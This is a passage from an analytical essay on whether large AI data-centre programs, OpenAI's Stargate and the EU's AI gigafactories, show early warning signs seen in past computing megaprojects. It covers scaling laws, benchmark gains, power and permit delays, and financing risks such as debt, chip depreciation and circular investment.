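DARPA hoped in 1983 that faster computers would make expert systems intelligent, but had no measurements to show that they would. Today's builders do have measurements of what extra computing power achieves. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and researchers have found that its prediction error falls in a regular way as they use more computing power to train it. These measured relations are called scaling laws, and a common form is:

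L = E + k / C^b

L is the prediction error and C is the computing power used for training. E is the part of the error that more computing power cannot remove. The constant k sets the size of the rest of the error, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known versions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their results imply that E is 1.69 and b is about 0.15, if the model and its training data grow in the best proportion. The numbers vary with the data and the fitting method. The table starts from a removable error of 0.25, close to that of their paper's main model.

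| Computing power | Removable error | Total error | Typical probability given to the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 0.18 | 1.87 | 15.5% |
| 100 times as much | 0.13 | 1.82 | 16.3% |

Halving the removable error takes about 100 times as much computing power. This return is poor but predictable, which explains why companies want such large data centres.

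The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model gains as its prediction error falls, and nobody can calculate from that error how often the model will complete a long task. Small improvements in accuracy at each step can matter a great deal in such tasks. If a proof has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the proof 11 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it 60 percent of the time.

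Profits are even harder to predict from scaling laws. A better model earns little if competitors release similar ones and prices fall. Predictions from scaling laws also depend on developers continuing to find enough good training data.

The stated goals of both programs therefore have no theory gap, because both are to build computing capacity of a kind that already works. There would be a gap if the goal were an AI that can do any job, or one that earns back $500 billion, because no scaling law gives the computing power needed for either.

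### Results on fixed tests

AI systems improved very quickly between late 2025 and late 2026. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to its maker's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

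Major results in mathematics came the same month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was released in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

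This is strong evidence that the technology is still improving, but weaker evidence that computing power is the cause, because developers also changed their training methods and software. In Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, roughly half the score of Claude Fable 5.2, so having one of the world's largest data centres does not guarantee the best model. Even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly six in ten freelance projects.

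### Delays from power, permits and budgets

The known delays in both programs have causes other than faulty technology. Stargate's main difficulty is electricity. According to Cleanview, its developers are building 6.8 GW of their own power generation, and no AI company has bet more heavily on this approach. They avoid waiting for a grid connection, but a data centre can't open until its power station is built and licensed. Cleanview found that Stargate's sites were taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors, despite the fast start at Abilene.

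Public opposition could make permits harder to get. Surveys collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* show that 71 percent of American adults oppose building AI data centres in their area. The share who think data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent between January and August 2026.

Europe's delays come from national budgets. The AI gigafactory call was due to close on 12 November 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the deadline moved to 3 December for large sites and to 4 February 2027 for medium sites, so that governments could finish their budgets and commit money.

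The call gives groups up to 18 months after signing a contract to open a site. A group that signed in January 2027 would have to open by July 2028, close to the mid-2028 target reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The deadline for medium sites is now 12 weeks later than first planned, so they could open as late as October 2028 if every later step takes as long as planned.

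The delay is small, but its cause is worrying. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 countries signed the agreement to buy computing time. The Human Brain Project also relied on matching money from outside the EU budget, and most of its shortfall came from partners who didn't provide that money.

### Customers, suppliers and investors

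OpenAI has contracts to use Stargate's data centres, so the sites have a customer. But OpenAI also leads the program, and it can pay Oracle for many years only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

Other companies' interest in the sites is more reassuring. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the 900 MW project next door, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that a developer could find another tenant if OpenAI pulled out of a site. But if OpenAI pulled out because demand for AI had fallen, other tenants would probably be scarce.

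Some of the money will also return as rent to the investor that supplied it. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and in August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

The gigafactories will have public customers from the start, but not many. If governments exactly match the EU's €1 billion, the first phase guarantees €2 billion in sales over five years. That is only 6 or 7 percent of the likely €28 billion to €35 billion cost of building all seven sites. If the second phase gets all its money, the share rises to about a third.

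The companies must find the remaining customers themselves. Bidders have to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, but the customers don't have to be European. American cloud companies may be the main customers at first and may keep control over the services they run there. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the program could depend on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce.

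One group of bidders, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, wants to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Nokia would supply the network between the sites, while Nscale and Verda would supply software platforms for training and running models. Since these three would be suppliers, their bid is not evidence that anyone will use the gigafactory.

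### Scoring the seven signs

The first third of Stargate's four years ended on 21 May 2026, so nothing after that date counts as an early sign. For the gigafactories, the first third of the period from the opening of the call to mid-2028 ends in March 2027.

| Sign | Stargate, by 21 May 2026 | EU gigafactories, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slipped milestone | Disputed: 10 GW due to be "committed" by the end of 2025 | Present: deadlines for bids moved by three and 12 weeks |
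| Replaced target | Absent: the investors and sites changed, but the goal did not | Disputed: "100,000 chips" became 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Theory gap | Absent | Absent |
| Overtaken hardware | Absent: commercial chips | Absent: commercial chips |
| No independent review | Disputed: lenders can refuse money, but no outside body judges the program | Disputed: outside experts help choose the sites, but EuroHPC JU runs the program and audits the results |
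| Expert departure | Uninformative: engineers often move between rival companies | Absent |
| No committed user | Disputed: OpenAI is both the user and the leader | Disputed: public buyers cover only a small share of the cost |

Stargate's milestone is disputed because "committed" has no fixed meaning. A company could count a site as committed when it announces the site, signs a lease or borrows the money to build there. In September 2025 the partners had plans for 7 GW and expected to secure the full 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of the year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). Stargate's plans passed 10 GW no later than August 2026, when OpenAI signed the SB Energy lease.

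"Stargate" has also changed meaning. It was first announced as a new company that would invest the money, but heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* later reported that OpenAI and Oracle were apparently planning 4.5 GW of "Stargate sites" outside that company and without SoftBank. This changed who would pay, but the goal was still to build capacity for OpenAI, so it doesn't count as a replaced target.

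The change to the gigafactories' target is harder to judge. In February 2025 the European Commission promised around 100,000 of the latest chips per site. A large gigafactory must now have the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s. That is much lower than the original target if the Commission meant the latest chips available when the sites open, because each of those will equal several H100s. But the target for large sites has hardly changed if the Commission meant about four times the power of JUPITER, Europe's largest AI supercomputer, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The number of sites that will receive funding has risen to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

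Several of the warning signs work badly for projects that companies finance. Companies can keep their schedules private, so outsiders may never learn that a milestone has slipped. A company can also drop a site for good commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with the Abilene expansion. Independent review is hard to define when the main outside reviewers are lenders, who check whether they will be repaid rather than whether the program is meeting its goal.

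### Debt, ageing chips and circular investment

Taxpayers paid for most of the six older projects, and none of them depended on making a profit. A company-financed program can build everything it promised and still go bankrupt, so outsiders need to watch its finances as well as its technology.

Debt makes delays more expensive. If the developers of the Shackelford campus borrowed 80 percent of its estimated $53 billion cost at 7 percent, they would owe about $3 billion a year in interest, or $8 million a day. A two-month wait for a permit would cost nearly $500 million if they had already borrowed the full amount. The cost would usually be lower because lenders tend to release the money in stages. The American exascale machine Aurora survived several years of delays because the government could wait, but a borrower might not be able to.

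Chips also lose value quickly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent and that Shackelford will cost about $15,000. Both sites come to $38 million per megawatt, so the difference reflects how much more computing power per megawatt Epoch AI expects from newer chips, not prices anyone has paid. If the estimate is right, Abilene will soon compete with data centres that provide the same computing power for half the money. The Fifth Generation project also suffered when other hardware overtook its own, but in this case newer commercial chips are overtaking older commercial ones.

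Accounting can hide this loss for a while. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them. If it buys $20 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it reports a cost of $3.3 billion a year. If they are worth using for only three years, the true cost is $6.7 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its profits. An outsider can look up the assumed lifetime in a public company's accounts and compare it with how soon the company replaces its chips.

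Circular investment can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. In September 2025 NVIDIA signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed NVIDIA's systems. Such a deal can make sense if the AI company later finds enough paying customers. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large buyer.

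### The cases for and against building

The optimists' best argument is that the usual technical fears have not come true. The data centres work, and AI systems keep improving on tests that researchers set in advance. In the 1980s, DARPA-funded researchers could show this kind of progress in speech recognition but not in vision. Construction also continues on a large scale, with $89.5 billion of data centres being built in Texas alone in August 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. If AI agents can do even 40 percent of freelance projects well, the market for their work could be very large. The buildings and power stations will also outlast the first chips, so developers can install better ones later.

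Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect investors to lose money. By the time MITI's Superspeed Computer and the SAGE air defence network met their technical goals, faster commercial machines had taken away much of the Superspeed Computer's value, and missiles had done the same to SAGE. Stargate could also lose value if competitors offer equally good models at lower prices, or if better software reduces the need for computing power. Eighteen months after the launch, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) said that the organisers still had to prove they could turn their $500 billion plan into real infrastructure. Since then, Abilene has shown that they can build one large site, but not that they can finance and power the rest.

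Optimists about the gigafactories can point out that public buyers pay only for sites that open and pass an audit. The program also lets European companies keep sensitive data under European law. Its chips will still come from abroad for now. According to european.cloud (2026), the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, to help secure them. Sceptics doubt that European customers need data centres of this size. If they are right, the gigafactories could open on time with all their chips, but rent most of those chips to the American companies that Europe wanted to depend on less.
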